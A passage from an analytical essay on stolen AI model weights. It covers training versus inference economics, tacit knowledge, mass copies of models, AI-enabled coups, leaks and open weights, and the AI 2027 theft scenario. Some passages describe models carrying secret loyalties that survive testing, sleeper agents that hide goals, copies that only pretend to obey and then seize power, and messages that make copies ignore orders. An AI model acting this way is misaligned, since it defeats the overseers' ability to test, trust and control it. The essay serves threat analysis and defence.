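At the highest security level, government help is probably unavoidable. Gekker and colleagues say that no single company can handle threats from states, and RAND expected SL5 to need the national security community. IFP, a Washington think tank, has published a RAND-affiliated proposal for a national sprint to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough to catch a state's agents, and the best network encryption equipment is available only to governments and their contractors. But Brundage thinks that requiring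 government clearances for everyone wouldn't work, because so many key researchers at American labs are not citizens.

A company that relies on a government for vetting, equipment and intelligence can keep its weights from foreign spies, but this reliance gives the government a good deal of influence over the company. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. It says that weights are significantly harder to protect when the company's own government is prepared to use force or hacking at home.

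## The view that power lies in training and running models, not in holding the file

Some people think lasting power belongs to whoever can train the next model and has enough chips to run the current one at scale, so the argument over securing weights concerns the wrong asset. They argue that a thief who copies the file gets neither the ability to train nor the chips, and that the stolen model won't improve after the theft. They can accept everything Muffett says about hopeless security and still think the owner will survive the loss.

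### Who pays for the ability

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the economic case in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He wrote it soon after OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through long intermediate steps before answering. o1 did better on a hard mathematics test when it used more computing power on each question. Employees at leading labs were also reporting that much bigger pretraining runs had brought only modest gains.

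Ord supposes that training stays at about the level of GPT-4, and that further progress comes from using 100 times as much inference on each task. In that case, a thief who takes the weights saves the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Even as the systems improve, that saving falls by a factor of about four each year, on the figures Ord cites, because better methods and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of training such a model. The thief still has to pay for inference, which is now most of the cost for anyone who wants to use the model as widely as its owner does.

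If *T* is the cost of training and *I* is the cost of running the model over its life, theft saves this share of the total:

T ÷ (T + I)

When both are $500 million, the thief saves half. If inference rises 100-fold to $50 billion, the thief saves about 1%.

Ord also gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two ways of buying ability:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

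Increasing inference 100-fold is worth about as much as increasing pretraining 25-fold, because two orders of magnitude of inference are worth 1.4 of pretraining. Getting the same improvement through pretraining would have cost the developer around $12.5 billion, and a thief could have copied the result for nothing. If the developer relies on inference instead, the file contains only $500 million worth of training, and every user, including a thief, has to pay for the extra inference on each task.

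The $500 million understates what theft saves, since Denain and Wu found that final training runs are a small part of development costs. If *T* includes the failed experiments and comes to $5 billion, the thief saves 9% in the high-inference case. The formula also leaves out the gain to a thief who couldn't have trained such a model at any price.

In a version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* revised eight months later, Ord (2025) says only that the value of securing weights falls "somewhat". He adds an exception for thieves who need excellent performance on a few tasks, such as getting information for a biological weapon. These thieves can spend heavily on a handful of questions, so inference scaling makes more models good enough to be dangerous.

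A forum post, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, is more optimistic and argues that terrorists would struggle to afford much output from a stolen frontier model. At the time, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 a task at its most expensive setting. But a serious group could probably find the $60,000 needed for twenty such tasks, and the post estimates that inference costs fall roughly tenfold a year. It also notes that upload limits protect smaller models less well.

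### Whether pretraining stopped growing

Ord offered the plateau as a scenario and said he was unsure whether pretraining had stalled or slowed. In February 2025 he put the plateau at the level of GPT-4, and by October he had moved it to GPT-5.

The evidence since then is mixed, but most of it goes against a complete stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), puts growth in training compute for frontier models at roughly fivefold a year. Ord gave the same rate for 2020 to 2024, before the supposed slowdown, although the RAND figure covers all training, not only pretraining. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* speculates that GPT-5.5 could become the base for a new generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o was for o1 and o3. One commenter on the forum post thought the age of trillion-parameter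 models was very likely over, but Kimi K3 has well over a trillion parameters.

The evidence on the other side is that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but improved on Anthropic's index of ability. This fits the idea that pretraining has slowed, but it gives little support to Ord's conclusion. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so a thief who copies the file also gets the benefits of that training. Ord's argument depends mainly on whether a developer uses its computing power before or after it saves the file.

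In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the writer Gwern argues that the gains from inference spending tend to end up in the weights. He says much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. When the model reaches a correct answer after a long search, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. The next model then needs less searching to solve similar problems.

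Ord considers this possibility too, using AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. It started with random weights. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and DeepMind trained it to predict the results of that search, which made the next round of searching better. After 29 million games against itself, it reached a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, its rating was still 3,055. Someone who stole the final weights would have had a professional-level player that cost almost nothing to run, without paying for the 29 million games DeepMind used to train it.

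In Go, the rules decide who has won, but it is harder to tell automatically whether an essay or a business plan is good. Ord noted in October 2025 that no lab had visibly made the full cycle work for language models. His argument therefore still applies to ability that users have to buy again with every answer. But developers also pay for inference, so they have a strong reason to make less of a model's ability depend on it.

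### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

Someone who wants to train the next model also has to know how. RAND calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They include ways of choosing training data, methods for improving a model after pretraining, and tricks for running it faster.

Better methods give a developer a large advantage. According to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years ahead gets eight or nine times as much out of the same chips.

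A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but can use a stolen insight to improve every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model because of it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made any language model they trained much more useful.

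The same insight usually exists in several places. A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal document and in the memory of the people who developed it, so a spy can hack a laptop, steal the document or get an engineer to talk over a drink. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the idea behind the transformer, the design modern language models are built on, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other insights, such as the idea of a reasoning model, are visible in the product.

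RAND's list of ways to steal insights has 44 entries, six of which it added after its study of weights. The new entries include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, getting secrets out of people in conversation and approaching former employees. The experts judged that even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could feasibly use several of the methods on the list, because they depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

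The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know the whole method. At higher security levels, this could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to hurt productivity more than securing weights does. A coding assistant with access to all the company's code may also undermine these divisions by showing employees things they aren't cleared to see.

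If the knowledge needed to train models leaks more easily than the weights do, power based on the ability to train them looks less durable than before. A partial answer is that this knowledge is useless without chips, data and engineers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which competed with leading American models on several tests. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek's methods saved a lot of computing power, but someone who stole them could not have trained V3 without servers.

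Servers would not be enough either, because some of what engineers know has never been written down.

### What espionage gave the Soviet bomb project

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied tacit knowledge among nuclear weapons designers. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can copy it in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps can't be, so people generally have to learn it from one another or by doing the work.

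In *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints the article, American designers say that a recruit with the right physics background needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write a classified textbook containing everything he knew, but couldn't.

The planners of the first bomb project had badly underestimated this sort of work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. Less than three years after the laboratory's first plans, it had a technical staff of around 3,000. They had to learn how to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles, set off the charges at almost the same instant and shape plutonium, a metal that nobody had handled in quantity before.

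In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description and a detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb. No member of the American project joined the Soviet one, so the case is a fairly good test of how much documents alone can help. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, already had his own design in progress but decided it would be safer to copy the American one.

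The documents let the Soviet team try fewer approaches in parallel, but the team still had to learn how to build the bomb. Casting the explosives and getting them to detonate evenly required long testing. In 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy because the scientists knew too little about production. Khariton was once asked why he needed as many as 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". The first Soviet test came in 1949, four years after the documents arrived, which was slightly longer than the original American project had taken.

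Tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of the four years, because the Soviet Union also had to create an atomic industry to make the plutonium, and having a diagram of the bomb didn't remove that work. Khariton also had some reason to play down what his team owed to a spy. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and set out to copy the same bomb, yet it took five years. Personal contact therefore didn't obviously make the work faster, though Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority.

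MacKenzie also acknowledges some counterevidence. Foreign countries' first nuclear tests all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the vital skills can't be learned from a distance. Livermore, the second American laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's documents, and its first two tests, in 1953, still fizzled. But it had deliberately tried a new design instead of copying the old one.

The comparison with AI depends on what the thief has stolen. Fuchs delivered a description of a bomb, but someone who steals a model's weights gets something closer to the bomb itself, because the weights are ready to run on suitable chips. The Soviet case is a better guide to the theft of a training recipe. It suggests the recipe would spare a new team many wrong turns but still leave it with a great deal of work. Unlike the Soviet team, a rival AI company can often hire people who did the original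 work.

### Models that can do the research

Someone with Fuchs's diagram still needed the skill to work out why a casting had cracked. But a model that can fix code, run experiments and interpret the results puts some of the researchers' skill into a file that anyone can copy. A thief who takes such a model can use it to help train its successor, which makes the distinction between having a model and being able to make the next one less clear.

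AI companies already use their models this way. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimates that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That figure covers tasks done without human help in October, and is up from 23% in March. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that the success rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

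According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users' spending at up to $23,000 a day.

Anthropic may be further along. It wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. She bases this on an investigation by METR, the evaluation group where she works, though she took no part in it.

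A thief would probably get worse results than these from the same model. OpenAI's agents work with OpenAI's code and tools, and its researchers correct them. In an earlier OpenAI report, from September 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. A team that had never trained a frontier model would be worse at correcting the agents, choosing priorities and judging results.

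The agents' skills were also uneven. They succeeded at 79% of tasks on monitoring training runs but only 25% of those on writing the code that runs models for users. A thief would need good code of that kind to run a stolen model efficiently on many chips.

Running the agents is also costly. At $2,400 a day for 250 working days, each researcher uses about $600,000 worth of AI a year. A thief with its own chips would avoid the seller's profit margin but would still have to pay for the chips and electricity, as Ord's argument predicts. The experiments the agents design need computing power too, and OpenAI expects this to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

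Automation therefore weakens the argument about expertise more than the argument about chips. If success rates keep rising as they did between March and October, a thief will need fewer experienced researchers to use a stolen model. The thief will still need chips, and probably more of them, because the agents doing the researchers' work need them too.

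## The view that copying strengthens whoever holds the weights

Weights are easy to copy, which makes them hard to guard but also helps their owner. A bank that wants a thousand more programmers has to recruit them and teach them its systems, and some will leave. A company that has trained one model to program can run a thousand copies the day training ends, or a million if it has enough chips. People who hold this view think weights give power mainly because they let a few people do things that used to need the cooperation of many.

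### How many copies the training chips can run

The chips that trained a model can run it afterwards, so the size of the training run gives a rough idea of how many copies the owner can run at first. Suppose the model uses *N* parameters for each token and trained on *D* tokens. Running it takes about 2*N* operations per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires working out how to adjust each weight, which adds about 4*N* operations per token, bringing the total to about 6*N* per token, or 6*ND* for the whole run.

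If training lasted *T* seconds, the chips performed 6*ND* ÷ *T* operations a second. Running the finished model at the same pace, they can produce

tokens per second = (6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ T

The model's size doesn't affect the result, because a bigger model needs more chips to run but also needed more chips to train in the same time. With 30 trillion training tokens and 100 days of training (8.64 million seconds), the owner can run the model at about 10 million tokens a second. If each worker processes 10 tokens a second, the owner has about a million workers.

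Ten tokens a second is fast for a person. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even quick readers take in fewer than ten words a second, and people write more slowly than they read. The copies also work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for the average American employee, so a million copies work as many hours as nearly five million people. But the formula assumes that chips generate text as efficiently as they train models, which is usually optimistic, and it leaves out the compute needed to read long documents. A copy also can't yet fully replace a worker. In October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

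In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats his 2024 estimate that the computers used to train a very powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He was referring to the clusters he expected by about 2027. If a person produces ten tokens a second, even one million such copies would produce 100 million to a billion tokens a second, which is 10 to 100 times the output in the example. The output in the example is therefore enough for about a million copies at human speed, but well short of Amodei's estimate.

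The number of workers an owner can run grows more slowly than the cluster. Developers usually split extra computing power evenly between a bigger model and more data, so a training run with ten times the computing power uses about 3.2 times as many tokens. If the run takes the same number of days, the owner ends up with about 3.2 times as many workers, though presumably better ones.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated a much higher number of copies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power used to train it could then run it for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, enough for roughly 300 million copies to work for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. The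 copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to fit more copies on each chip.

Karnofsky's number depends mostly on the size of the training run. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, the same calculation gives about 32,000 copies running for a year. Forethought's estimate for 2030 ranges from the equivalent of 5 million human workers to 50 billion, mostly because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to match a brain.

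The number of workers also falls if each task needs more inference, as Ord notes about Amodei's millions in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. If a model needs 100 times as much computing power per task, it can take on only a hundredth as many tasks at once, so the million workers in the example become 10,000. This matters more for mass surveillance than for weapons design. Reading a whole country's email takes little thought per message but a vast number of readers, while 10,000 excellent weapons designers would be more than three times the technical staff of wartime Los Alamos.

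*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky by a self-described non-specialist, argues that his conclusion doesn't depend on such enormous numbers. That seems right for seizing power in a single country, where a few battalions have sometimes been enough.

### Copies that start with the same motives

The idea predates language models. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen if people learned to copy human brains into computers before they learned to build human-level AI. He expected the copies to multiply quickly, wages to fall, and total wealth to rise. He later told Gizmodo that one could train a single emulated brain to be a good lawyer and then make a billion copies of it.

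Hanson was mostly interested in wages and growth, but Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, noticed that copying could also solve a problem of trust. An employer can never be sure what a new recruit will do under pressure. But copies of one saved mind all start with the same motives, so the employer can learn about the others by putting some through staged situations and inspecting their software. Different experiences might still change the copies' motives, so the employer replaces each copy with a fresh one after a short spell of work.

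Shulman thought a government could use this method to staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", with perhaps one copy to watch each resident. A government could use the same police to enforce a liberal constitution, so he didn't assume the result would be a tyranny. Two states that distrusted each other could also send joint teams of copies to inspect each other's laboratories.

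Language models fit this scheme better than emulated people in one respect, because every new session can start from the same file and nobody has to persuade the old copy to accept deletion. But they fit it worse in another, because developers don't understand a model's motives well enough to rely on staged tests. Amodei says models are known to behave differently in different circumstances, so a serious problem might not show up during testing.

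Hanson wasn't convinced, and replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution and human organisations produce strong shared values in small groups but much weaker ones in large groups, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain. He added that shared values don't guarantee good coordination, and that contracts and property rights already provide much of it. He also thought that an owner who kept resetting everyone to one version would lose what the copies had learned. The copy that is best on average may be worse at every particular job than a specialist, and there may be no easy way to merge the specialists into one mind. But he granted that copies doing similar work would coordinate somewhat better than strangers.

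His point about merging looks weaker for AI models than for brains. Developers already do something like merging in reinforcement learning, where many copies' attempts improve one shared set of weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel included merging among the advantages of digital workers in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay about a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. He wrote, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), that people focus on how smart a single model will be and overlook "collective advantages" that have "nothing to do with raw IQ".

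### Rulers who no longer need willing subordinates

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove a limit on a ruler's power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, so power is spread more widely than a dictatorship's constitution suggests. AI that could do all their jobs would let a ruler replace them with systems trained to obey one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then achieve little, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped in the takeover.

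Davidson gives an example from Ghana in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Officers there had seized power, but discontent spread so widely that they handed it back to a more democratic government. They needed other people's cooperation to keep the country functioning. A government with enough capable AI workers might have managed without that cooperation.

Military coups are very rare in established democracies, and Davidson worries more about elected leaders who remove the checks on their power one at a time, as in Venezuela. Such leaders normally need an ideology that supporters can rally behind and officials willing to carry out each step. Amodei similarly argues that autocrats today depend on people to carry out repression, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He fears that automated weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button".

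Copying could make a plot much easier to keep secret. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 soldiers and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose the plot needs 1,000 robots running the same model, and there is a 1% chance that this model exposes such plots. The chance that the plot stays secret is then 99%.

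Both figures are extremes. Soldiers don't decide independently, and Davidson, following the political scientist Naunihal Singh, argues that this is why coups work. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side, so plotters seize a radio station, announce that they have won and hope nobody contradicts them. For the same reason, Davidson thinks secret control of about 10% of an automated army might be enough for a coup, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

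Copies of a model don't all behave alike, because they receive different inputs and their outputs are partly random. If a model exposed a coup plot in one of every 10,000 conversations, it would do so about 100 times in a million. But a warning would help only if it reached someone outside the plot. Davidson and colleagues want developers to configure AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

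### How a loyalty gets into every copy

Most customers can't make a model obey them in this way, because the developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. Someone who holds the weights can train it to stop refusing. AI companies already let some staff do research with versions that have few safeguards.

An owner might not need to hide the loyalty. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government threatened by a rival power hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The developer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but gives them no clear rule for when the two conflict. They obey some illegal orders, although nobody designed them for a coup. In another scenario, a company replaces its senior engineers with a model that will do anything legal, including some steps that could later help someone seize power.

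A secret loyalty is harder to plant but could spread further. A chief executive who had replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help design its successor and pass the loyalty on, until a version ended up in military robots. The army might test the robots thoroughly and still find nothing, because the tampering took place years earlier and the models had learned to pass tests. Researchers have built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that conceal a goal until they can act on it.

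Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three of their best models, about ten minds get to decide almost everything.

The same mechanism could protect against a coup. If a model reliably refuses to help anyone seize power illegally, every unaltered copy refuses too, so a plotter can't look among them for a few that are willing. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models this way. They also suggest storing a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several safe places, so that inspectors can tell whether somebody has since changed the file. But a fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty the model already had when training finished, and a determined leader could order a new model without the refusals. So they also want companies to divide control over training among several teams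 and share access to their best models with outsiders.

In the coup argument, a group that seizes a state needs its lead only until it has won, so six months might be enough. After that, its armed force and its control of the data centres protect it, and Davidson and colleagues think it could stay in power indefinitely. They list theft of weights among the reasons why more organisations might get frontier AI, but put more emphasis on pressures that would leave fewer organisations with it, such as rising costs and governments merging companies into one national project.

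Their scenarios need AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as planning and hacking, and the most alarming ones also need robots that can replace soldiers. Neither condition fully holds yet.

### Shared flaws, and work that still needs people

Copies of a model share its weaknesses as well as its loyalty. Bribing one human guard leaves the others honest, but a message that makes one copy ignore its orders will probably work on most of the others. Davidson and colleagues list this among the ways a coup could succeed, since a group with much better hacking tools might take over many robots at once through a shared flaw. A sitting ruler who replaces a thousand soldiers with copies of one model faces the same danger: the ruler no longer has to worry about each soldier's conscience, but can lose the whole force at once.

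Copies are also worse than their numbers suggest as a source of advice, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* advisers are equally good and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is *r*, averaging their estimates reduces error as much as averaging this many independent advisers would:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With *r* = 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent advisers. That value is only an illustration, and *r* might well be higher for copies of one model. The copies can still do a million separate jobs, as Amodei expects, but they can't check one another's judgement very well.

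An owner can get some variety by giving groups of copies extra training for different jobs. This improves their skills and perhaps corrects some errors, but a flaw in the original model may survive it, as may a secret loyalty designed to last. Using models from several developers is a better precaution, and Davidson and colleagues recommend it for armed forces. But it removes part of copying's appeal to a would-be autocrat, who would have to secure the loyalty of each developer's model.

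The argument assumes that the owner can choose what the model is loyal to. Kokotajlo thinks nobody can reliably do that yet. Davidson and colleagues reply that an owner might attempt a coup anyway, using a model that only pretended to obey. The coup could succeed at first, but the AI systems would then take power from the owner.

Software can't do every job the owner depends on, either. People still have to build the chips, repair the servers and keep the power stations running. They can strike, and a technician who disconnects a data centre stops every copy in it. An owner who depends on a few thousand such people has fewer to satisfy than a traditional ruler, but those workers would have unusually strong bargaining power.

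Robots could eventually weaken that position. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could fall below $1 with mass production, but says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks. Until then, the claim that a ruler could do without human cooperation is much more convincing for office work than for the industry that supplies the chips.

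Copying also helps a thief, who can run as many copies as their chips allow. If one state steals another's weights, the state with more chips therefore has the advantage. The theft doesn't help people whose government already runs millions of copies, and it may put a second population in the same position. Amodei warns that even if several powers have equally good AI and none can defeat the others, each could repress its own citizens, who would have no such AI to defend themselves.

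He mentions undemocratic countries that host large data centres but have no frontier developer. Their governments could seize the data centres and run the models inside. They would have little chance of training a successor, which is the real source of power according to the previous argument, but they could monitor their own citizens without one.

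## The dispute over whether leaks would check concentrated power or worsen it

If a government depends on a model that nobody else has, an employee or a hacker can quickly end that advantage by publishing the weights. Opponents could then run the same model on whatever chips they had. Even a government that has sidelined its courts and voters can't recall a file from thousands of private computers, so some people see leaks as a last check on power. Others expect the copy to go to a rival state or to criminals, and expect the owner to tighten its control in response.

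### What a leak could do for the public

The threat of a leak might restrain a ruler even if nobody carried it out. A ruler who replaced the police with copies of one model would have to worry about opponents getting the same model and studying it for weaknesses, so he would have reason to keep some human officers. But the threat would restrain only a ruler who plans to depend on exclusive control of the model for years, and a coup may need just a few months of it.

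A public copy would also let outsiders search the model for hidden loyalties, but leaked weights don't include the training data or code. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the data as well, and ideally the code and its history, because planting a loyalty may take special techniques that are much easier to spot there.

People could also use a public copy to defend themselves. After hackers broke into Hugging Face, its security team investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* treats this as a lesson about control, since a company that sells access to a model decides what customers may do with it. But this defense didn't require a leak, because Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 deliberately. As long as good open-weight models exist, a leak gives the public only the stolen model's lead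 over them, which is roughly six months of progress.

### The open letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

An open letter that NVIDIA and other companies published on 24 July 2026 comes closest to an organised defence of leaks, though it defends releasing weights deliberately. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories and says Microsoft led the effort. The signatories include Google and OpenAI, which keep their own best models closed.

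The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers. Outsiders may not be able to tell when a closed model has failed or been breached, whereas many researchers can examine an open one and fix its flaws. The signatories admit that altered versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thinks open models make an extreme concentration of power in the AI industry less likely. Before the letter, Seger (2023) had already listed outside oversight and decentralised control among the benefits of open release, and the removal of safeguards among its dangers.

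The signatories call unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models a legitimate concern, and want targeted legal and commercial measures against them. Some of their reasons for favouring open release also apply to a leak, because a copy on your own computer works the same whoever put it online. But a hospital or a newspaper can safely build on a model released under a licence, while using a stolen one would carry a legal risk that would hardly deter a criminal group. A leak therefore serves law-abiding users less well than a release of the same model would.

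Amodei replied on 27 July. By then Anthropic was the most prominent company that hadn't signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and critics were accusing it of protecting its own business. NVIDIA has a business interest on the other side, since it sells chips to anyone who runs a model. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

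His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build better models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. This danger is the same whether or not the models are open. He also fears that somebody will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model will have serious alignment problems, meaning it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Open weights can make this second danger worse, because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use. But he thinks stopping American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't reduce it, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

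Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but not that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. For example, he argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years, even if the effort went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips and industrial-scale distillation.

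He was writing about release, but his reasoning is a stronger argument against theft. An authoritarian state that stole a frontier model would make what he feared most more likely. A thief who published a model would skip the safety tests, and might even publish one that its developer had held back because it failed them.

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten is calmer about misuse. He values open weights because they let people enter an AI-dominated future as "free yeomen" instead of "corporate serfs", but he stays neutral on whether to restrict them. He reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that governments will react to the first small attack. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack might not come first. A leak makes this more likely, because open-weight models usually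 improve step by step, while the leak of an unreleased model could give the public several steps at once. A government could respond by stopping the next release, but it couldn't undo the leak.

### Who ends up with the copy

The argument that leaks would check concentrated power depends on the weights reaching everyone, but most thieves would have reasons to keep them private. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, considers the possible motives and concludes that a state is unlikely to publish what it steals, because its diplomatic relations would suffer if the world found out. The owner could prove the theft by training the model in advance to respond to a secret passphrase, then trying the phrase on the thief's version.

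A rival state is probably the likeliest thief of a closely guarded model. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that Chinese theft of weights from a leading American company was "quite plausible", and said the two countries were constantly hacking each other. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that without better security American labs are "just building AGI for the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. Such a theft would limit the owner's power abroad, since a rival with an equal model is harder to threaten, but it would do little for the owner's citizens, who would have no more access to the model than before.

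A company that stole a competitor's weights might lower prices for customers if it could sell the model openly, but that would be hard to do without revealing the theft. Banerjee also doubts that a thief could undercut a developer with far more chips, so the better use would be private, such as speeding up the thief's own research. One more company would then have frontier AI, and if the thief and the developer were in the same country, their government could still pressure both.

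Criminals who got the weights wouldn't constrain the powerful. Removing a model's safeguards takes little expertise or money, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. The first danger listed in *Securing AI from exfiltration* is a terrorist using an unguarded model to make a bioweapon. Such an attack would probably strengthen the government, because frightened voters tend to accept emergency powers. Criminals could also sell the weights. Banerjee mentions a possible price of over $100 million, but doubts they would be worth that much if free models were only a couple of months behind.

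The remaining possibility is a leaker who wants everyone to have the model. This might be an employee with a grievance or a principle, or an activist hacker, although Banerjee thinks hackers of modest ability are very unlikely to be able to steal from a frontier lab. Models have been leaked to the public, but the known cases are a biased sample because publishing a stolen model reveals the theft, while spies keep theirs secret. The people most able to steal a well-guarded model have the least interest in sharing it.

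### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, describes what might happen after a rival state steals a model's weights. An invented American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese company, DeepCent. By early 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which helps it find better methods three times as fast. Agent-2 is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but thousands of copies can work at once. OpenBrain uses the model only internally.

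China's leaders have already debated whether to steal the previous model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one. They expect OpenBrain to notice any theft and improve its security, so they may get only one chance. In February 2027 they take Agent-2. The thieves use an insider's login to get into about 25 servers and copy about 4% of the file from each, slowly enough to avoid an obvious jump in traffic. The active part of the operation takes under two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors the network detects a strange transfer, but the weights still get out. Russia has also been trying to steal the model but fails because it started too late.

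The theft has nearly the opposite effect from what supporters of leaks hope for. The public gets no access to the model, and the White House tightens its control over OpenBrain and adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has cut its main AI data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 working on its research.

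A scenario can't show that this would happen, since its events are invented. Still, a government that has just lost a military advantage to spies would have obvious reasons to react this way, probably regardless of how many companies it had to supervise. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later story with three leading American companies, China steals Agent-2 again. The White House adds staff to all three security teams, and the companies keep racing because any that slowed down would lose to the others. In that version DeepCent does plan to release its altered copy as "Deep-1", so a state that steals a model may sometimes let outsiders use it.

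### Whether the threat of theft slows a race

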